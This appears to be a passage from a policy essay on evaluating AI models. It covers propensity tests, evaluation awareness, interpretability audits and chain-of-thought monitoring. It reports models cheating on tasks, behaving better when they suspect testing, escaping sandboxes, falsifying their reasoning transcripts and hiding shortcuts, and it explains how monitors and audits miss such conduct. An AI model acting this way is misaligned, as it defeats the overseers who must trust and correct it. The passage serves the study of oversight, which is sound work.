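A success is also much more informative than a failure. An attacker can try repeatedly, and a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰). A model that fails may only have lacked a suitable tool or better instructions. A capability score is therefore a minimum, and someone with more skill or patience than the testers may get the same model to do more.

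### Measuring what a model tends to do

In a propensity evaluation, testers give the model an ordinary task with a forbidden shortcut available and count how often it takes the shortcut without being pushed to. The usual target is reward hacking, which means passing the checks on a task while violating the task's purpose. For example, a coding model might edit the test that its program keeps failing. The purpose is that of the person who set the task, so a sceptic can use the term without granting that the model has purposes of its own.

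Scoring is harder here because a good cheat looks like a success. Human inspectors miss some cases, and so do the AI models that often replace them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into a standard set of coding tasks so that software can recognise when a model uses one. The experiments also vary how much the instructions reveal about the shortcut, to test whether a warning prevents only the cheats it describes or also ones that nobody anticipated.

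The largest public comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

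| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table could be due to chance. Faisal reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to the best models' or to Gemini 4 Neon's. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance.

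Propensity results, unlike capability results, help people decide how much freedom to give a model and how closely to watch it. If a model rarely cheats, a company could reasonably let it tidy the company's files while staff check only a sample of the work. With a model that cheats in half its runs, someone would have to check everything, which might take longer than doing the job by hand.

### From test scores to behaviour in use

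The dispute about understanding comes up again when people use a test score to predict what a model will do elsewhere. Those who think models are brittle expect a high-scoring model to do much worse outside the test, while those who think models have general competence expect it to do about as well. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure.

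In the joint essay in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to outscore experts on most existing benchmarks soon, but argue that the benchmarks have poor construct validity. For example, a model that resolves isolated software problems better than any person may still be unable to do a software engineer's job. The *AI 2027* group agrees that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller, and treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

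Evidence from 2026 supports part of the objection. Models sometimes get a good score without doing the task. In July, AISI reported how often five models tried to cheat in its hacking tests, for instance by searching the internet for a solution or attacking a system that wasn't the target. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and the lowest rate was 7.8%, for Claude Mythos Preview. These are minimum figures, because AISI's automatic monitor can miss cases. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems.

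NIST, the American standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for when an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in the situation the test is meant to imitate. Finding the answer online shows that a model can search, but it is little evidence of whether the model could attack a network nobody has written about. AISI has people check its published scores for this reason. Asking the models is no substitute for these checks, since they called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

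Other evidence from 2026 has weakened the objection, at least where the test closely resembles the real task. AISI's simulated network had no planted weakness, and in July OpenAI's models compromised part of Hugging Face's real infrastructure. In mathematics, proving a famous open problem is itself the real task, so there is no gap between the two. These cases show that hacking and mathematical ability are not limited to benchmarks.

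People still disagree about how well AI systems can do jobs that are hard to score. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Much of a researcher's work can't be checked against a known answer. The disagreement is now about how far success on checkable tasks carries over to this other work, which people can study by comparing test scores with performance on the job.

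Propensity tests have a more serious validity problem, because different tests of the same tendency can disagree. Gray Swan found the same cheating rate for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports average rates of about 10% for Fable and 30% for Opus on another set of tempting tasks. Both results can be correct, since the tests offer different temptations, but a claim like "the model cheats 4% of the time" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tasks.

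A model's behaviour can also depend on the other agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents (autonomous copies of a model). Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer that tested these agents one at a time would have seriously underestimated how often they would cheat in a team.

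A sceptic might call the agents' behaviour in a group imitation, and someone else might say that the agents learn what their group permits. On either view, a company that plans to use a team of agents has to test them together.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer tests a model 300 times and it never fails. The result sounds reassuring, but how much it proves depends on a short calculation. If the model fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

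(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The bound for 300 clean runs is 1%. A model that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a product would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses.

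To bring the bound down to one failure in a million, the developer would need about three million runs without a failure. That is feasible for short questions that can be scored automatically, but not for tasks that take an agent several hours. Testing alone will almost never provide enough evidence about rare disasters, whether or not language models really understand.

Repeating a scenario usually adds less evidence than testing a new one. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 25 scenarios, each repeated 12 times, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario. The developer then has only 25 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 11%. Real repeats fall between fully independent and identical, so developers who publish a failure rate should report the number of different scenarios as well as the number of runs.

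The scenarios also have to resemble what customers do. A hospital could run 300 varied tests of a diagnostic chatbot in English and learn very little about how often it would fail in Portuguese.

### When a model behaves differently under test

The calculation assumes that the model fails as often in use as it does in the test. If a model behaves better whenever something suggests that testers are watching, the 3/n bound applies only to its behaviour under those conditions. More runs would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't measure the failure rate in use.

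AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In an AISI test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Mythos 5.2 behaved well in Anthropic's own tests. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model was less likely to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain what it does. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of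 unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

Anthropic also measured how often the model treated a situation as a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that an AI judge scored transcripts using evidence from the model's internal states. In 43% of them, the judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The 43% is compatible with AISI's 96%, because a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it, and the two organisations used different tests. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

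Suppose a developer has 300 clean runs, and the model considered the possibility of a test in 96% of them. If those runs provide no evidence about ordinary use, only 12 informative runs remain, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 22%. This assumption is pessimistic, since many of the 288 excluded runs are probably informative too. Even the remaining 12 might not be, because a model could react to a test without any sign of it in what the testers record.

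Some sceptics will reject the words "considered" and "awareness" altogether. They can still accept the underlying worry if testers state it as a difference between two conditions:

D = (failure rate without a sign of a test) − (failure rate with one)

To find out whether a model behaves clearly better when there are signs of a test, testers give it the same task many times, add such a sign to a random half of the runs, and compare the results. They don't have to decide what the model intends or suspects.

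The experiment by peralice did almost exactly this. It added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour," which cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate on one task from 34% to 7%, so D was 27 percentage points. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two 5.2 versions again share one underlying model, so the result is also relevant to Mythos 5.2.

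The experiment was small and used a single task designed to tempt the model, and peralice calls the work tentative. The 34% also isn't the cheating rate in ordinary use, because the task was an obvious trap and the model may have reacted to that even without the extra line. But developers could easily repeat the experiment on many tasks and with many different signs. They could publish D next to every failure rate, which would answer much of cheema's complaint.

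Testers should remove signs that a model is being tested, and an unresolved disagreement shows why. After AISI tested Mythos 5 in July, both AISI and Anthropic found it the most aggressive of the models they compared. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. As testers remove the signs of a test, the improvement should persist if training is the cause and shrink if awareness is.

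Developers can also use a model's suspicion that it is being tested to excuse bad results. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer shouldn't be able to discard a failure because the model thought nobody would be hurt.

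### Outside testers and published reports

A developer that tests its own product chooses the scenarios, the number of attempts and the results it publishes. Outside testers reduce this problem if they have enough access and independence. The joint essay calls for independent audits, and Illinois has become the first American state to require frontier developers to undergo them.

METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2 shows how much an outside evaluation depends on the terms agreed with the developer. METR was not paid, which removed one reason to please Anthropic. But it worked from ordinary software access to the model and some information from Anthropic, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR disclosed all of this at the top of the page, so readers can allow for it. Its later study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic drew on much more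 internal information. An auditor who can test only the finished model can't tell whether the developer discarded bad results or stopped testing early.

Gray Swan has a different possible conflict of interest. Faisal reports that the company pays for its public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. This gives it a commercial reason not to embarrass its customers. Gray Swan publishes the data for each model and environment, so others can look for signs of favouritism.

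Independent researchers often have no agreement with the developer. Someone who tries to make a product misbehave may be breaking its terms of use, and could lose the account or face a lawsuit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a safe harbour for outside evaluators, and the joint essay recommends one for independent researchers. A safe harbour would protect people who test in good faith. A legislature could limit it to researchers who stay out of other people's systems and report dangerous findings privately before publishing them. The measure would do little harm whichever view in the dispute is right, since researchers who find nothing wrong do the developer no damage.

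Published safety reports let outsiders examine a developer's reasoning as well as its test scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case that its models are safe into numbered claims and gives the argument for each. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Among its limitations, the report lists that awareness of evaluations "may be more prevalent than we believe". Critics can accept some claims and dispute others, which is much more useful than arguing about whether the product is "safe".

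Governments need their own testers to check such reports. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science, and Ziosi writes that California will have to strengthen the network of organisations able to evaluate AI. Under the state's law, companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies verify them, so if those bodies were weak, the companies would in effect be assessing themselves. Britain is further ahead. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems since it was founded in 2023, examining their abilities in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology.

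Government testing has risks too. AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access during its July test, as it then normally did in hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default. Testers should weigh the harm a test could do as well as the price of staff and computers, and a test of a dangerous ability needs containment that works even if the model turns out to have that ability.

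### False assurance

The most damaging criticism of evaluations is that they make people feel safer than they are. Anthropic, for example, had tested Mythos 5's behaviour and found it roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's and better than that of nearly all Anthropic's other models. AISI then saw Mythos 5 misbehave in about a fifth of its runs. In the system card for version 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in hacking tests.

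The harm from false assurance depends on what people do after a good result. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten of every 100 new models have a dangerous tendency, and that testing catches five of them, which their developers withdraw. Five dangerous models then reach the public instead of ten, which reduces the expected harm if people use the models as they would have without the tests. But if the good results lead customers to trust the models with twice as much important work, the expected harm is the same as with no testing, and if customers trust them with even more, it is greater.

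A developer can profit from this trust while bearing little of the harm. Tests can also serve as advertising, since customers can take a frightening score for hacking ability as a sign that the product is powerful. People who suspect that talk of catastrophe is marketing have a fair reason to distrust a company that announces such scores for its own product.

These are reasons to limit what a good result can justify, but testing is still better than not testing, because a company without tests would still release its models and customers would know even less. AISI's test of Mythos 5 revealed a problem that Anthropic's own testing had not made clear, and Anthropic changed its risk rating. Evaluations are therefore most useful for finding faults. A serious failure can justify holding a model back, but good results shouldn't be enough to give it control of a hospital or a power grid.

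Developers could also make their results harder to misuse by stating in advance which results would be worrying. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk of misaligned behaviour from Mythos 5.2 is low, and agrees that the model falls short of the higher threshold for biological weapons, but objects that scores rise with each model and Anthropic then decides whether they are high enough, without making clear what score would have crossed the threshold. Readers of a safety report can't tell how hard a test was to pass unless the developer explains what would have counted as failing.

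## Looking inside models

A developer can learn from a test that a model failed, but not which part of its computation went wrong. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. It might also help with models that behave differently when tested, because people could examine a model's internal state as well as its behaviour.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can see every number in its computation, but the numbers are hard to interpret because there are billions of them and nobody chose them. A model turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer using the surrounding text. As Schüle explains, "play" therefore gets different vectors in "the children play" and "theatrical play". Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations, and most interpretability methods read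 or change them.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest method is a linear probe. Suppose a company wants to detect requests for help with a crime. Researchers collect a few thousand prompts, label each one harmful or harmless, run the model on them and record the activation vector h at one layer. They then fit this formula so that it gives a value near 1 for harmful prompts and near 0 for harmless ones:

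p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in the vector, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe also works on prompts it was not trained on, that layer contains information that separates the two kinds. Running a probe alongside the model adds almost no computation.

A probe finds only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It re-describes each vector as a combination of features drawn from a very large set, with nearly all of them at zero for any given token. One half of it computes the feature strengths f from h, and the other half uses f to build a reconstruction, ĥ. Training minimises

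‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Some versions penalise or cap the number of active features instead. With λ = 0.1, a description with an error of 1 and feature strengths adding up to 50 scores 1 + 5 = 6. A sparser one with an error of 3 and strengths adding up to 12 scores 3 + 1.2 = 4.2, so training favours it although it is less accurate. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly, guess what it represents, and name it accordingly, for example "AI regulation".

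### Tracing and intervening

Researchers trace a computation backwards from one answer. They estimate which late features contributed to the chosen token, then which earlier features contributed to those, and so on until they reach the prompt. Keller and Eisenmann report that models contain circuits (groups of connected parts) that support symbolic reasoning in several steps. A traced path is a hypothesis, which researchers test by running the model again with only one internal state altered.

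Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary results from a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of 129 two-option questions correctly. When the experimenters added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. Features that respond to harm interacted with a refusal feature, and together they reduced attention to the correct option. Suppressing only the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so we can't tell from the 48.1% score alone whether the model was avoiding the right answer or had lost track of it.

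The intervention is better evidence than a probe would have been, because a probe can read information in a layer that the rest of the model never uses. When researchers change only one state and the behaviour changes with it, the state must have some influence on the behaviour. But a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model, so careful researchers compare the chosen change with random changes of the same size. If the behaviour does not change, another part of the model may be doing the same job as the altered state.

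### The Othello experiment

The best-known use of these methods in the dispute about understanding is a 2022 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training on about 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only about once in 10,000 times.

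Li's team wanted to know whether the model had picked up surface patterns in the lists or was keeping track of the position. They trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong. A more complicated probe, a small neural network, got only 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong when the team attached it to a model with random weights, which suggests that the probe wasn't working out the position by itself.

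The team then altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and the model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that can't arise in a real game, so the model couldn't have memorized those positions from its training data.

Later work corrected this account twice. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a linear probe works almost perfectly if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Because the model predicts moves for both players, these categories are more useful to it than black and white. The first linear probes failed because the researchers had chosen the wrong categories, so a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent.

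The second correction came in 2024, when Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others found evidence that the model works out the position using many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. They couldn't rule out that it had also learned one compact procedure, but their best guess was that it relied on a collection of rules of thumb.

Othello-GPT refutes the idea that next-token prediction can only produce a record of which tokens follow which. It is also evidence of understanding in the functional sense, in one tiny domain, though a patchwork of local rules is less impressive than a general grasp of the game. It does not refute the octopus argument, because an Othello position follows from the moves and the rules, so a good enough learner can recover it from text, but the feel of a coconut can't be recovered that way. Researchers could also check every answer against the true board,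 but they have no comparable way to check most of what a large language model represents.

### Finding faults and finding aims

People who regard a language model as a statistical artefact may still want tools that show why it malfunctions. Others hope to use the same tools to catch a model pursuing a hidden aim. A recent method has served both purposes.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, so a fluent one could be wrong. The team checked its main findings by other means.

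Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The model had sometimes replied in Russian for no apparent reason, and the descriptions helped auditors trace the fault to malformed training data, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*. This kind of debugging is worthwhile whether or not models really understand. The auditors also found signs that the model was treating evaluations as tests without saying so. The rate of such signs exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was being tested. Rates just above 5% are weak evidence, because the rate in ordinary use, which serves as a measure of noise, was 4%. The stronger evidence is that the rate changed as predicted when the researchers made the tests more realistic or altered the model's internal state directly.

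Besides adding signs of a test to a prompt, researchers can suppress the model's internal signal associated with those signs and see whether its behaviour changes. When Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the rate rose to roughly 8% after Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with recognising evaluations.

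| Use | Can the case for it do without aims and beliefs? |
|---|---|
| Tracing a malfunction to faulty training data | Yes |
| Flagging harmful requests with a probe | Yes |
| Checking whether training removed dangerous information or only hid it | Yes; "information" can mean answers that somebody is able to extract |
| Checking whether good behaviour depends on signs of a test | Yes, if researchers alter the signal and measure what changes |
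| Finding a behaviour that a model conceals | Mostly; "conceals" can mean that the model does it but denies it when asked |
| Certifying that a model has no hidden aims | No |

The last use requires a theory of what an aim would look like inside a model and why it would keep guiding behaviour in unfamiliar situations. People who firmly believe that models have aims don't have such a theory either, and its absence ought to worry them more than it worries the sceptics.

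*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives a practical example of the third use. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" hazardous material, such as knowledge useful for hacking. Shone and Dunlap examined individual neurons in publicly available models trained this way, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Anyone who downloads such a model may be able to recover the knowledge, which matters to people on every side of the debate about understanding.

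### Audits of models with planted behaviour

Researchers can measure how well auditors find hidden behaviour only if they know what is hidden. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to have one of 14 behaviours each. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invented citations about AI safety, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

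The team trained each of the 14 behaviours into models in two ways, using either sample conversations that displayed it or documents that described it. The models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the team also trained them not to, again in two ways. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each tool.

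| Extra tool | Uses the model's internal state? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, only chat | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Reading transcripts from an automatic testing program | No | 30.9% |
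| Pushing the activations towards "honesty" | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools were all ways of asking better questions. Tools that use internal states raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confession.

An extra tool can make an auditor perform worse by misleading it. Models that the team pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these. In other cases the agent missed a useful clue. One planted behaviour was to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder brought up features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which was close, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

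Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, except on one model, which was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. On that model, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, which drew its attention to features about governance. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case because the autoencoder made a difference there.

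These figures could understate what interpretability can do. Haiku 4.5 is far from the best investigator available now, and a stronger one might make better use of the clues. In an earlier experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, three of four human teams detected a planted objective of exploiting flaws in the reward system. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents using their method, which describes activations in words, outperformed agents with other tools on a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. But real cases could be harder than any of these, because a narrow quirk trained into a model may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops gradually over the whole of training.

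### When a simpler method does better

The biggest setback for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came from a Google DeepMind team that had invested heavily in them. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the team's 2025 publication, whose title includes "Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research". The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt missing from its training data. Probes that used an autoencoder's features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar prompts.

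One possible reason is that an autoencoder is trained to give a short, roughly accurate description of a vector, so it loses whatever falls into the reconstruction error, including details that may matter for the task. A probe uses the full vector and is trained directly on the distinction its makers care about.

This comparison favoured the probe, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Auditors often don't know what to look for and have no labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap found a similar pattern for single neurons, which usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples but helped an auditor find behaviour that nobody had labelled. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described sparse autoencoders as "a valuable tool". Both assessments can be right. A company that wants to detect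 a known danger should start with a probe, while one that doesn't know what is wrong may get a useful hint from an autoencoder, though AuditBench suggests that it should try varied prompts first.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can search this text for signs of trouble without access to the first model's activations.

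The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how useful this can be. OpenAI stated afterwards that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got in, but the system wasn't running at the time. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) adds that the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, relied on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and on the agents' message board. The agents had looked extensively for ways to falsify or delete those transcripts. METR found small, successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out better ones it had missed.

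A model's written reasoning is useful for monitoring if it helps predict what the model will do, even if sceptics are right that it is only more text and doesn't reveal a mind. The evidence that it helps is mixed. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added hints about the answer to their questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1.

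Training can make the text even less informative, as Google discovered by accident. In a small training run that was not part of any product, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

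Suppose the 26% increase reflects the actual number of shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it mentioned about 89 and left 11 unmentioned. By the end it took 126, mentioning about 80 and leaving 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts had become about four times as common, but someone who counted only the mentioned ones would have seen a small improvement.

The penalty was the likely cause, because in a similar Google run where the grading process could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This explanation doesn't require the first model to have learned to keep secrets. Training reduced whatever it penalised, which included mentioning shortcuts as well as taking them. The same could happen to a probe if developers penalised a model whenever the probe raised an alarm, so they should keep some detectors out of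 training and use them only to check the result.

Written reasoning may also become less useful even without such a mistake. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models were poor at following instructions about how to write their reasoning, which makes it harder for them to disguise that reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, which nobody knew when it came out because the test did not exist yet.

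By November OpenAI was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two warning signs: how well a model solves problems without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. Better pre-training and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase the second. Both are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning.

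### A measure or a research bet

The interpretability team at Anthropic used to aim to explain completely how a model works by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of behaviour that has already gone wrong. Lindsey gives the decline of written reasoning as one reason for the change. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

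A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had made a similar turn away from what Nanda and colleagues call "ambitious reverse-engineering". Two of the leading teams have now narrowed their aims, so outsiders should not plan on a full explanation of frontier models soon. But partial explanations are needed more than before, because companies now have real incidents to investigate.

Whether interpretability is a robust measure depends on the size of the programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme costs 10 units and that ordinary fault-finding recovers 6 of them whatever models turn out to be. The chance that the methods will one day expose a dangerous system in time has to justify the other 4. Someone who values that outcome at 100 units needs to give it only a 4% chance. Someone who thinks no such system will exist would prefer a programme that costs 6 units or less. A modest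 programme of probes and fault-tracing is therefore robust, but a much larger one is a bet on which reasonable people could disagree.

A legal requirement to prove a model safe through interpretability would fail the test for a different reason, because nobody can meet it. A developer might offer a clean audit instead, but AuditBench suggests that this would be weak evidence of safety. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and an audit finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour falls from 10% to about 4.5%. If the audit's detection rate is 22.2%, the average success rate on the hardest group of models, the chance falls only to about 8%. Even these estimates are generous, because the AuditBench agent made ten guesses in every run, and a real auditor would have to work out which of them, if any, was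 right.

Reading a model's written reasoning comes closest to a robust measure today. It needs no special access to the model's internals, and a sceptic can judge it by its results. By OpenAI's own account, it would have given early warning of a real breach. Developers can do it now without penalising the model for what it writes, and can publish the share of known shortcuts that the reasoning failed to mention, so that everyone can see when the method stops working.

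Developers could also keep models available after an incident. According to Henry, METR could not run the main model involved in the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. METR's 91-page report does not contain the word "interpretability". Investigators need the weights to repeat the event, attach a probe or test an explanation by intervening on the model, and storing the weights securely costs little compared with training.

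## Limits on AI authority and protection against damage

Some faults will get past every test and every inspection of a model's internals. How much harm they do depends on what the system controls and how well people cope when it goes wrong. Companies and governments can change both without knowing what is wrong with the model, by limiting the system's authority and by investing in resilience, the ability of a society or system to absorb damage, keep working and recover.

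### Opposite reasons for the same limits

Nobody can yet reliably predict what a language model will do in situations unlike those in its tests, and an unexpected action does more damage when the system has wide authority. That is enough to justify limits on a model's authority. People who think models understand nothing have a further reason to keep them away from important decisions, since a system that can't grasp what a decision means shouldn't be making it. People who think models have aims of their own don't want to give power to a system that might use it against people. Both can accept the argument from unpredictability even though their premises are nearly opposite, which helps explain why both groups behind the joint essay in Asterisk endorsed limits.

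In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) published guidance on AI agents that is useful whether or not language models really understand. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies warn about agents with more access than they need, which would be a concern with any unreliable software. They also warn about misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour. They recommend the same controls for all these risks, including isolation, continuous monitoring and strict limits on privileges.

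### What a limit looks like in practice

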